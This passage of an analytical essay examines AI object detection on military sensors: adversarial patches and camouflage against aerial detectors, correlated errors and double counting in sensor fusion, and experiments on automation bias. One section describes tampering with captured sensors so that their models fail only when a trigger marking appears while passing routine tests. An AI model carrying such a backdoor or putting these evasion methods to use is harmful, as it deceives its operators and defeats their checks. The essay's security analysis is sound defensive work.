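Researchers have spent more effort on a stranger method, altering an object so that a neural network misidentifies it but a person does not. Zhang and colleagues cite the best-known early experiment, from 2018, in which Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that made image-recognition software classify it as a rifle, although a person could still easily see that it was a turtle. Most earlier demonstrations had changed the pixels of a digital picture. Athalye's team designed the pattern to keep working as viewing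 conditions changed, so it worked on a solid object in front of a camera.

How much this matters to a military sensor depends on whether an enemy can do the same to a vehicle seen from the air. Zhang and colleagues first tested the attack digitally, by changing pixels in small standard test images. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 73 per cent to 8 per cent when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18 per cent when the attacker had to guess. But an enemy can rarely change the pixels inside somebody else's sensor, so it usually has to paint or print the pattern on the object, and the pattern must still work in sunlight, at a distance and from an awkward angle. Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding objects in this way is less of a risk to the US military than the research literature implies, and that cheaper, simpler tricks often work better.

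Recent experiments mostly support them. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed a decal to hide a vehicle from detection software in images taken from above, using only colours their printer could reproduce. They stuck the decal on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without it, from distances that imitated a drone's view. The software still found the vehicle in all 21 pairs whose imitated height fell within the range they had simulated.

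Those 21 failures do not rule out the 12.1 per cent success rate that the simulation gave for a view from nearly overhead. If the true rate were 13.3 per cent, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be (1 − 0.133)²¹, or 5 per cent, so the trial is evidence only against rates above about 13 per cent. Even that limit may be too low, because the photographs came from only seven poses and so were not 21 independent trials. The decal worked once, in a photograph taken from closer than the simulated range. Distance also mattered in the simulation, where the decal succeeded against one program 69 per cent of the time from below 30 metres and 4 per cent of the time from above 50 metres.

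Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report a much larger effect from patches pasted into aerial images by computer. Their detector, the older model YOLOv3, scored 56 per cent on the original images, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. A specially designed patch on the car's roof reduced the score to 6 per cent. A random pattern on the roof reduced it to 20 per cent, so most of the drop came from covering the roof rather than from the patch's design.

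Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the design of their patches. That explanation fits their results for patches on two sides of the car but not for patches on the roof. Shrestha and colleagues ran the same kind of control and found that between half and nine-tenths of the decal's apparent success against detectors came from having an object on the vehicle, whatever was printed on it.

Printed patches have lowered a detector's scores for real cars filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up. Woo and Lee's table of outdoor results, which cites a 2022 experiment by Du and colleagues, lists average scores between 20 and 75 per cent of the normal level. Whether that hides a car depends on the score the detector needs to report one. The attacker knew which detector to design the patches against, and the cameras were far lower than most surveillance aircraft would be. A long lens would make up for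 some of the extra height, because the effect depends on how finely the camera can resolve the pattern.

The cheaper tricks need no computation. According to TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, US Central Command's technology chief said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft from above when there are tyres on its wings. In July 2026, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* described Russian trucks painted in zebra stripes. The laboratory's Todd Humphreys said that such trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, so an AI system "may not realize what it is looking at". This is a reasonable guess about why the stripes might work, but it doesn't show how often they do.

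Measuring how often a disguise defeats a detector would take some care. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of disguised uncrewed boats, used detectors that found 91 to 96 per cent of the undisguised boats. Counting every miss would include boats that the weather had already hidden, so the study counts a miss as a success for the disguise only if the detector could see the boat before it was disguised. An analyst in wartime has no undisguised boat for comparison. When reports stop, the cause could be fog, a fault, a successful disguise or an empty sea.

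### When an enemy captures the sensor

Designing a pattern to fool a detector is easier with a copy of the detector, and an enemy can get one by capturing a sensor. Sensors are harder to guard than a data centre because drones crash and ground sensors sit unattended. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, sorts attackers by how much access they have. Some can only put things in front of the sensor and observe its output. Others control part of its software or have the device in their hands, and the best equipped can open its chips in a laboratory.

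If every sensor in a fleet runs the same model, an enemy who captures one can study the model used by all of them. Giving each sensor a slightly different model might help, but a pattern that fools one network often fools others too, and Oesch and colleagues say that nobody has established whether this would protect a fleet. The RAND test gives a rough idea of how much a stolen copy would help the enemy. Attacks designed with full knowledge of the classifier reduced its accuracy to 8 per cent, and attacks based on guesswork reduced it to 18 per cent, so secrecy provided little protection in that test. The enemy would still have to make the pattern work on a real vehicle.

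Altering the software on sensors that are still in service would be worse. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker could use what they learned from a captured device to make the remaining ones fail only under particular conditions. The software might detect trucks normally until a certain marking appeared on one. It would pass routine tests, so its users would have good reason to trust it.

Engineers can build a sensor that runs only approved software and can prove this to its owner. These measures stop crude tampering, but the approved software may contain a hidden fault, and the proof doesn't establish how the software will behave on untested images. Some devices erase their cryptographic keys when they detect tampering, so an enemy who can trigger the erasure may be able to disable the device when its owner most needs it.

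The real break-in that Oesch and colleagues describe was much less sophisticated. In 2021, hackers gained access to 150,000 live cameras belonging to customers of the security company Verkada, which had neglected basic measures such as strong, unique passwords. The hackers did not need to capture a device, which is a reason for a military programme to secure its network before worrying about laboratory attacks on chips.

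Zhang and colleagues expect that a force will need days to weeks to develop a response after it discovers that an enemy is fooling its software, and perhaps only hours to install new software. They do not estimate how long the discovery will take, which they say "depends on luck and spot check frequency, or statistical alerts".

### Would a person have noticed?

Hart's objection assumes that an analyst watching the feed would have noticed what the software misses. The best-known comparison supports her. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, puts Maven's accuracy at roughly 60 per cent, falling below 30 per cent in bad conditions, and human analysts' accuracy at 84 per cent. The Kyiv Independent describes the figures more narrowly, as the rates at which soldiers and Maven correctly identify a tank, and gives the lowest figure for snow. Newer software may have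 closed the gap. Manson also said that Maven's team struggled to compare the software with people because it lacked a baseline for human performance, so 84 per cent is not a reliable constant.

In other cases, people miss things. Kraus retells an episode from a live American raid in which a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Camouflage and decoys can fool both people and software, and some new designs are meant to fool both. *VFACamou* (2026) presents a method for generating clothing patterns that hide the wearer from drone detectors, and reports that the patterns also reduce how often people spot the wearer, so an analyst with the full video might miss that person too.

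Software can also use signals that people read poorly. Hart's example is spectral imaging, which measures many separate wavelengths of light and can flag unusual objects for an analyst to review. Paint that looks like the surrounding leaves may not match them at other wavelengths. A thermal image can reveal that a realistic inflatable tank has no warm engine, unless its makers have added a heater. Software that combines radar, infrared and ordinary images may do better than a person looking at the ordinary image alone, if the sensors do not share an error.

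The time required also means that, in practice, nobody would have looked at the discarded tiles. At five seconds per tile, an analyst could review the 1,090 reports in the launcher example in about an hour and a half. Reviewing the 998,910 discarded tiles would take nearly 1,400 hours, or about 35 working weeks, to find at most 10 launchers. At 84 per cent accuracy, the analyst would find eight of them, assuming no loss of attention over eight months of almost entirely empty pictures.

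Hart's argument is strongest for objects that look odd but that an analyst would probably recognise at a glance, such as an aircraft with tyres on its wings or a truck in zebra stripes. If the disguise works against the software, the truck gets a low score and no report is sent. A sensor that transmits image chips only for its detections would then withhold an image that an analyst could have read correctly.

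## How errors spread when sensors direct one another

A false report does more harm when other sensors act on it. Suppose the software on a drone misidentifies a water tanker as a missile launcher and sends a detection record. The record cues a second drone, which means it directs that drone's sensor to the same place. The second drone runs the same software and also reports a launcher, and so does a third. A fusion program, which combines reports from several sensors into one estimate, merges the three records into a single track. The commander sees one symbol on a map, labelled "launcher, 98 per cent".

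This could happen in the four-layer network that Cartwright and Kandasamy propose, where the layer above the sensors does the first fusion. People can see some output from both layers, but the third layer is the first whose output is mainly for them. Hart cites writers on the ethics of autonomous weapons who think people have as little control over such chains of algorithms as over a landmine. That is an exaggeration where the network only reports, because someone still decides what to do about the track, though that decision depends heavily on whether the 98 per cent is right.

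### Three reports that count as one

The figure comes from a standard calculation, which assumes that 1 per cent of the places the sensors examine hold a launcher, so the odds before any report are 1 to 99. It also assumes that each sensor detects 90 per cent of launchers and raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of the other places. A report is therefore 18 times as likely where there is a launcher as where there is none (0.90 / 0.05 = 18). By Bayes' rule, each report multiplies the odds by 18 if the sensors' errors are independent.

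| Reports of a launcher | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18 to 99 | 15% |
| Two | 324 to 99 | 77% |
| Three | 5,832 to 99 | 98% |

Errors are independent if one sensor's mistake about a place does not make another sensor more likely to make the same mistake. The three drones' errors are not independent, because the drones run the same model. If that model mistakes this tanker for a launcher every time, the second and third drones were certain to repeat the first one's report. Their reports add no evidence, so the probability is still 15 per cent.

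Even a small overlap in the sensors' errors makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the places without a launcher contains something that fools all three sensors, and that their other false alarms are independent. Each sensor still has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, so testing the sensors one at a time would not reveal the overlap. But three reports now give a probability of only 42 per cent that a launcher is present. Adding more sensors with the same weakness could not raise that probability above about 50 per cent, however many agreed, because they would all be fooled at the same places.

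### How often detectors make the same mistakes

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured the overlap using images from a driving simulator. One detector with one camera was wrong about 19.4 per cent of objects, counting both misses and false alarms. With four more cameras, the same detector was wrong about 9.7 per cent of objects from all five views. Adding one detector of a different design to the original camera gave almost the same result, 9.6 per cent. With five different detectors on that camera, the figure fell to 4.4 per cent.

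The cameras were all within 1.2 metres of one another, so the test probably understates what a second drone on the far side of a target would add. The comparison between detector designs is more useful. Two detectors from the same family, YOLO, both erred on 15.6 per cent of objects, while the best-matched pair of different designs both erred on 7.1 per cent. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been roughly 4 per cent for either pair. A fusion program can accept a detection reported by any detector, by a majority or only by all of them, but Nagao and Machida point out that no voting rule can correct an error that all the detectors make.

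*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists ways separate models come to share errors. Their developers may have used the same training data or architecture, or adapted the same large general-purpose model, called a foundation model. A military buyer could therefore get two products from competing suppliers that fail on the same objects. Different models can also fail together because they rely on the same faulty input, as *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues about groups of AI agents that vote. For example, three unrelated detectors would all put a truck in the wrong place if they used the same wrong map.

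Programs written separately can still share errors. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). In a million tests of 48 programs, two or more failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their errors were independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

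Voting still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. These programs received clean coordinates and did not have to recognise anything, so the size of the gain may not carry over to detectors. But the experiment is a good reason not to dismiss a second sensor just because it shares some of the first one's errors. It is still a mistake to multiply the two sensors' error probabilities as if their errors were independent.

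### The same report by two routes

A fusion program can also count a single report more than once. Stone Soup's *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for an open-source tracking library, gives an example with two sensors and two fusion centres. Sensor 1 sends its data to both centres. The second centre combines the data with sensor 2's and passes the result to the first centre. The first centre then has sensor 1's data twice, once directly and once inside a track that appears to come from somewhere else. In the simulation, its tracks had lower stated uncertainty than those of a network without the duplicate route, although both networks received the same measurements.

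In the launcher example, counting a report twice would raise the probability from 15 to 77 per cent. Double counting also distorts position estimates. Suppose two drones hold copies of one estimate, with a typical error of 100 metres, and repeatedly exchange and merge them as if they were independent. Each exchange halves the calculated variance, which is the square of the typical error. After five exchanges, the drones would report an error of 18 metres without having taken any new measurements.

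Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, simulated how double counting affects the tracking of a moving target. A car and a truck tracked a van and shared their estimates. Ordinary fusion worked fairly well at first, but as the double counting built up, the fusion understated the combined track's uncertainty and gave new measurements too little weight. When the van turned, the track overshot the corner. At that point, the car would have tracked the van better with its own sensor alone.

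Trackers can make related errors even if they exchange no data. Forsling and colleagues explain that two trackers following the same vehicle both predict its next move, so an unexpected swerve makes both predictions wrong in the same direction. Sensors that interfere with each other can also have related errors.

These problems are not unique to AI. In *A graph theoretic approach to data incest management in network centric warfare*, McLaughlin, Evans and Krishnamurthy (2005) studied how message delays cause double counting. On-sensor processing makes double counting harder to spot. A ground centre that receives the same image twice can easily recognise the copy. If it receives two tracks that different computers made partly from that image, the positions and scores will differ slightly, and the tracks will look like separate evidence.

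### Recording where each report came from

The most direct remedy is to list in every report the measurements behind it. A fusion program can then detect when two tracks both include sensor 1's image from ten past six, and count that image only once. *Distributed Fusion in Sensor Networks with Information Genealogy* describes work of this kind at George Mason University, funded by the US Navy's research office.

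A list of twenty sensor identifiers, at 8 bytes each, would add 160 bytes to a 100-byte detection record sent over the radio link, but the record would still be tiny compared with a picture. It is harder to separate the shared information from an estimate that has already been merged. Forsling and colleagues write that in a large network it quickly becomes impossible to keep track of which sensor extracted what. Even a perfect list of sensors would not have helped the commander in the opening example, because the three drones took three separate images. The record would also have to name the software version and its training data to show that the drones were likely to make the same errors.

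Stone Soup prevents double counting by removing the link between sensor 1 and the second centre, so that each sensor has only one route to the top. However, the second centre then loses sensor 1's data, and jamming the remaining link would cut that sensor off completely. Planners who expect attacks on their communications want several routes, but having several routes is what allows double counting.

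### Covariance intersection

Engineers who cannot tell how much two estimates overlap can use covariance intersection, a method of combining them that does not need to know. Let x₁ and x₂ be two estimates of a target's position. Each has a covariance matrix, P₁ or P₂, which describes the size of its likely error in every direction. The combined estimate x and its covariance P are:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

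x = P[ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂]

The program chooses the weight ω, a number between 0 and 1, to make P as small as possible. In covariance intersection the two weights add up to 1, so information that both estimates contain counts only once. Ordinary fusion of independent estimates uses almost the same formula but gives each estimate a weight of 1. Forsling and colleagues prove that P never understates the uncertainty of the combined estimate, however much the original estimates overlap, as long as P₁ and P₂ were not too small.

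Covariance intersection loses precision when the estimates are independent. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives the simplest case, two estimates of a single number that each have a variance of 1. If they are independent, ordinary fusion correctly reduces the variance to 0.5, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1. For two independent tracks with typical errors of 100 metres, ordinary fusion gives a typical error of 71 metres and covariance intersection gives 100, so the second track adds no precision.

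The loss is easier to accept when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose one drone locates a truck to within 10 metres east to west but only 100 metres north to south, and another does the reverse. Covariance intersection gives an error of about 14 metres in both directions. Ordinary fusion would give 10 metres if the two drones' errors were independent, as it assumes.

Covariance intersection corrects the stated precision of the network's position estimate, but it does not help establish that the object is a launcher. A similar weighting of the odds in the three-drone example would give 15 per cent, which is right if the three reports share the same error but much too low if they are independent.

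The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore also recommends checking a tracker's predictions against new measurements. A tracker predicts where the next measurement will fall and how far off that prediction is likely to be. If the track has a stated error of 18 metres but new measurements keep landing 100 metres away, some shared error or faulty assumption has made the stated error too small. The check works for position because new measurements keep arriving, but it would not expose the mistake about the tanker, because the track has the tanker's position right.

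### What happens to places nobody flags

Cueing also changes what the network collects. A drone sent to look at the tanker again cannot watch other areas, and over time this can make a detector's weaknesses worse.

In an invented example, a desert and a forest hold the same number of launchers. The software finds 90 per cent of those it flies over in the desert but only 30 per cent in the forest. Commanders first give each area 50 of their 100 flying hours, then divide each later 100 hours in proportion to the launchers found in the previous round. The desert produces three times as many finds as the forest, so it gets 75 hours. It then produces nine times as many and gets 90 hours. By the fourth round the forest has fewer than 4 hours and looks almost empty in the records. No sensible commander would follow such a rule blindly, but a scheduling program might. If engineers also retrained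 the software on the images collected, most of the new examples would come from the desert, where it already worked well.

A milder version of this problem exists in orbit, where CogniSAT-6's unattended mode takes a second look at the largest ship but not at a small or doubtful one. Reserving some collection time for places without a cue would limit the problem. If commanders in the example always split 20 of the 100 hours equally between the two areas, regardless of what had been found, the forest would get at least 10. The reserved hours would find fewer launchers at first, so they would be an obvious thing to cut for anyone asked to make the network more efficient.

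An enemy can exploit cueing by planting false cues. Hart warns that it will be hard to aim sensors securely with public material without a reliable way to detect fabricated media. A faked video of a convoy would still divert a drone sent to check it, even if the drone's own footage exposed the fake.

The cued sensor's report can also be weaker evidence than it seems. A launcher is more likely at a place another sensor has flagged, so it makes sense for the second sensor to lower its threshold there. Suppose this raises its detection rate to 97 per cent and its false-alarm rate to 20 per cent. Its report then multiplies the odds of a launcher by slightly less than 5, and the two reports together give a probability of 47 per cent. A fusion program that still multiplied by 18, the factor for the original threshold, would put the probability at 77 per cent, because it would count the first report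 twice, once directly and once through the lowered threshold.

### What a mixed network can correct

These problems don't justify going back to one analyst and one feed. In *Distributed Fusion Architectures and Algorithms for Target Tracking*, Liggins, Chong and colleagues describe surveillance systems that use different types of sensor with complementary and overlapping coverage. The sensors fill gaps in one another's coverage, and where their coverage overlaps, one sensor can check another.

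Replacing one camera with a different type of sensor can make the combined reports much more reliable. If all three cameras wrongly report a launcher at 1 in 100 of the places without one, three reports give only a 42 per cent chance that a launcher is there. If a thermal sensor with the same error rates replaces one camera, and its errors are independent of the other cameras' errors, that chance rises to 93 per cent. Whether the errors are independent depends on the object. The thermal sensor would help with an unheated decoy, but all three sensors might mistake a real tanker with a warm engine for a launcher.

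Sensors also have to report when they look and find nothing. In the original example, two independent reports of a launcher give a 77 per cent probability that one is present. If a third sensor looked and found nothing, the probability falls to 26 per cent. But if sensors send only detections, the fusion program cannot tell whether a silent sensor found nothing, was switched off or was pointing elsewhere. A short message saying "looked here, found nothing" would solve this and use very little bandwidth.

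Such messages can help a network catch faults that an analyst watching one feed would probably miss. If a drone's reports of trucks on a road fall from 40 a day to 10, its analyst may conclude that traffic has dropped. If a second drone covering the same road still reports 40, one of the two sensors probably has a fault, and someone can look at the images to find out which.

Overlapping sensors can provide an estimate of how many targets both have missed, which a single sensor's reports cannot. Suppose one sensor finds 90 real launchers, another finds 80, and 72 appear on both lists. The first sensor found 72 of the second's 80, or 90 per cent. If it found the same share of all the launchers, there are about 100 in total. Ecologists use this method to count animals they cannot see all at once. It works only if the positions are accurate enough to match the two lists and the sensors' errors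 are independent. If another 100 launchers sit under nets that hide them from both sensors, neither list will change and the estimate will still be 100.

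## Experiments on people who see only the machine's report

Most of the remedies described so far depend on a person looking at something, such as an image chip, a discarded tile or two tracks that disagree. The assumption is that people look when they have the chance and notice more when they do. Psychologists have tested both parts of it, mostly with students and simulated equipment, and neither always holds.

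### Checking an alarm against the original data

The experiments that most closely resemble the choice between a detection record and a picture took place in a simulated chemical plant. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, asked 256 students to inspect containers of a chemical while doing mental arithmetic as a second task. An automatic monitor showed a green light for each container it classified as sound and a red light for each it classified as faulty. The student then sent the container for rework or let it pass, and the penalty was the same for either kind of wrong decision.

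The monitor caught 80 per cent of the faulty containers and raised a false alarm on 40 per cent of the sound ones. Manzey and colleagues kept those rates fixed and varied how many containers were faulty, so that between 10 and 90 per cent of red lights were correct, depending on the group. The students practised with the monitor and then learned exactly how reliable it was.

In the first experiment, the students saw only the lights. When one red light in ten was correct, they eventually acted on about 16 per cent of the red lights. Of the 35 students whose red lights were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 per cent of them, a response psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

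Ignoring them made sense. Someone who sees only the light cannot tell a true alarm from a false one, so the best policy is to treat all red lights alike. If 30 per cent are correct, ignoring every one gives the right decision 70 per cent of the time. Some students in that group tried to compromise and acted on an average of 47 per cent. Since they had no basis for choosing which, they could expect to be right only about half the time:

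(0.47 × 0.30) + (0.53 × 0.70) ≈ 0.51

Manzey and colleagues conclude that when alarms are usually correct and nobody can check them, "there is no real need to keep human operators in the loop". An analyst who must approve "truck, 94 per cent" without a picture is in nearly the same position. They can contribute only if they know something the software did not use, such as that the road is closed.

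In the second experiment, students could open an image of the heat inside the container. Checking the image took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Students checked nearly every red light, even in the group where nine in ten were false, and that group made the right decision on 98 per cent of them. Checking took time from their other job. In the groups whose red lights were correct half the time or less, students completed about 61 arithmetic tasks, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

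The students did worse when the red lights were more reliable. When 90 per cent of the lights were correct, students acted on many without checking and made the right decision on 87 per cent, slightly fewer than if they had obeyed every light. They accepted a 10 per cent chance of being wrong when they obeyed a light, but not when they ignored one, although the penalties were equal. Being reluctant to ignore a light suits a chemical plant, but it suits intelligence work less well if obeying the report means proposing a target.

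The last two experiments made checking harder in different ways. The table shows how students responded when only one red light in ten was correct.

| Experiment | Students | Could they check? | Other jobs | Usual response to a red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56 | No | One | Ignored it |
| Second | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | One | Checked it |
| Third | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | One | Checked it |
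| Fourth | 60 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | Two | Ignored it |

Nearly doubling the time needed for a check made little difference, but a second extra job brought back much of the cry-wolf effect. The second job had a larger effect on the search for faults the monitor had missed. In one group, 7 per cent of the green lights were for faulty containers. Students with one other job checked about 40 per cent of the green lights in that group, and students with two checked about 9 per cent. The busier students had mostly stopped looking for missed faults, though checking was still their most common response to a red light.

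The participants were students working in short sessions, and their check always gave a reliable answer, which a photograph of a good decoy does not. The experiments therefore show how much people will use a check that works, which is probably the most favourable case.

### What a cue does to the rest of the picture

People who can see a whole scene may not search all of it. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested 16 people, half of them military. The participants sat in a room whose walls showed computer-generated hills and searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow on a simulated helmet display pointed towards every tank and half of the mines.

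On one trial in ten, the scene also contained a nuclear device, close to either a tank or a soldier. The experimenters told participants that reporting the device took priority over everything else. The device stood out from the background more than the other targets did, but no arrow ever pointed to it.

The arrows helped people find cued mines much faster than uncued ones, and just as reliably. But people found the nuclear device 72 per cent of the time when it was near an uncued soldier and only 53 per cent when it was near a cued tank. Nothing hid the device, but the arrow had led them to the tank, and many reported the tank instead.

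The design of the trials may have affected the size of the gap. Each trial ended when the participant reported one object, so someone who reported the tank could not keep searching. Every cued neighbour was also a tank and every uncued one a soldier, and a tank may attract more attention than a soldier even without an arrow.

In a later experiment by Yeh and Wickens, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted an uncrewed aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets. The cues were correct either 100 or 75 per cent of the time. Less reliable cues helped less with the expected targets, but they also drew less attention away from the unexpected ones. More realistic imagery made participants rely more on the cues when the cues were reliable, which suggests that a better picture may not make people more independent of the software.

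These displays are more than 20 years old, and an arrow on a helmet differs from a box drawn on a drone video, but the results still bear on Cook's proposal that analysts should respond to cues instead of sifting raw data. An analyst who has the full video with boxes drawn on it may miss an unboxed object that they would have noticed on plain video. Hart feared that tampering with the software's input could similarly make an analyst miss activity "they would normally catch unassisted". Even without tampering, if the software reliably marks a cheap decoy, an enemy might draw the analyst's eye away from a real launcher by parking the decoy nearby.

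### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or overlook what it does not report. Acting on a false red light without checking it is an error of commission, while overlooking the nuclear device because no arrow pointed to it is an error of omission. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even though its record is good enough to justify trust.

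The largest experiment with a military theme is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They did five practice rounds, then ten real ones in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

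In most rounds, the participant answered and then received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and made its advice right or wrong at random. The participant could then keep or change the first answer.

Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers. They did so more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in testing. The estimated chance of changing an answer after advice from an AI was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most.

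Participants may have changed their answers because they were guessing, not because they were biased. In the practice rounds, they identified an average of only 2.65 out of five aircraft, barely better than tossing a coin, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with an answer.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the results of giving the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed 14 per cent of their answers and the civilians 23 per cent. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was human or AI. How well the adviser had been tested made little difference to the civilians.

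In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide, but the civilians still switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to such distortions, and suggest that military education may help.

Their result is encouraging, but training is only one possible explanation. The cadets were better at the task before they received any advice. They got 77 per cent correct in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, so they had less reason to change their minds. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before chatbots were in common use. Hart, drawing on her interview with David Danks, writes that junior personnel "tend to trust technology in surprising ways". The cadets' results are modest evidence against that, at least in a test that took most of them about 12 minutes.

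The test also differs importantly from on-sensor processing, because participants looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer before the advice arrived. The reader of a detection record gets the machine's answer first and may never see the picture.

Better software will not necessarily cure automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The students who stopped checking reliable red lights fit that pattern. Better software can still mislead people less often. If a program is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its users catch half of the errors, 5 per cent of its reports mislead someone. If an improved program is wrong 2 per cent of the time and its users catch only a tenth of the errors, 1.8 per cent do. The users of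 the improved program catch errors in only 0.2 per cent of reports, compared with 5 per cent for the original program.

### Losing track of the scene

Automation can also leave people knowing less about the place they are responsible for, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. An analyst who has watched a compound for a week knows that a white truck arrives at about ten past six and that the driver usually goes inside. A colleague who receives only "truck, 18:10" every evening can learn the timetable, but will not notice if the driver waits one night with the engine running. If the software fails, that colleague will have to learn the place from scratch.

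Arthur, Ayers and colleagues argue in *Human-On-The-Loop* that analysts learn to recognise faint signs of activity by looking at many images over the years, and that analysts who process fewer images will gradually become less sensitive to those signs. They compare this with drivers who rely on navigation apps and remember less of the route. Three of the four work for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which employs many of the country's imagery analysts.

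This is informed opinion supported by an analogy. Arthur and colleagues did not measure any analysts' skills. The experiments above cannot settle the matter either, because none followed anyone for longer than a few hours. Arthur and colleagues still want machines to locate objects while analysts continue the deep analysis of images, which would keep those skills in use.

### When an anomaly becomes a threat

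Hart gives an example of how users can change what a sensor's report means without changing the sensor. A spectral imaging sensor flags something unusual, and an analyst reviews it and writes a report. A commander reads the report and orders an airstrike on the source of the unusual activity. If this happens often enough during an operation, people may subconsciously begin to read "unusual" as "hostile" and treat the anomaly detector as a threat detector, even though its performance specifications have not changed.

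This is an illustration, not an experiment. Hart took it from her conversation with Danks, and she doesn't name an operation in which it happened or estimate how often it might. She acknowledges that analysts know an anomaly is not necessarily a threat, but argues that habit and outside pressure can wear that knowledge away.

The story is plausible, partly because the usual feedback would be missing. If a strike destroys a tractor under an odd-coloured tarpaulin, the people who ordered it may never learn that it was a tractor. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) predicts a similar drift in general-purpose military AI, which operators are likely to use for untested tasks unless someone sets clear limits.

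Access to the sensor output would only partly prevent this. The analyst in Hart's example looks at the anomaly, but the commander may see only the report, and the mistake can arise when the analyst reports to the commander. A picture attached to the report would let the commander see the tarpaulin, but a commander who already expects a threat could still misread the picture.

### People and software on the same images

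All of this matters less if the software is better than the analysts. In the 2024 figures for Project Maven, analysts scored 84 per cent and the software roughly 60, but these figures are too old to describe current systems. There seems to be no newer public comparison of Maven and human analysts on the same images.

The newer figures that Kahn and colleagues give for its successor, the Maven Smart System, concern speed and staffing. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had needed more than 2,000. This is good evidence of higher productivity, but very little evidence of how often the system identified the right object.

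Few people propose using analysts alone or software alone, and the combined result depends heavily on what the analysts see. The 2024 figures can illustrate this if we assume that the software would find 60 per cent of the tanks, the analyst would find 84 per cent, and their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Share of tanks found |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 60% |
| Analyst checks only the software's detections | 0.60 × 0.84 = 50% |
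| Analyst alone, viewing everything | 84% |
| Analyst and software both view everything, and either can report a tank | 1 − (0.40 × 0.16) = 94% |

The second arrangement finds the fewest tanks, because the analyst can reject detections but cannot add any. Its purpose is to remove false alarms, which the table does not show. The last arrangement finds the most tanks, but it also produces the most false alarms and takes as much viewing time as using no software. It would find fewer than 94 per cent of the tanks if the software's boxes drew the analyst's attention away from unmarked ones, as the arrows did in the helmet-display experiment.

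A large medical trial has tested something close to the last arrangement. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results of this Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In one half of the trial, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the ordinary procedure. In the other half, radiologists worked with software that scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores.

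The radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for the pairs without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown 44 per cent fewer readings with AI. With software, then, people can view far fewer images and still find more of what matters. But the software usually replaced the second reading of an image. A radiologist still viewed every mammogram, and nobody in the trial worked from the software's report alone.

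Finding military targets is harder than screening for breast cancer. Clinics take mammograms in a standard way, and tumours do not change their appearance to defeat a particular detector. Researchers could also count the trial's misses, because women whose cancers the screening had missed later came back with symptoms. An army may not learn that it overlooked a launcher until the launcher fires, and often does not learn it even then.

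### When there is no time to look

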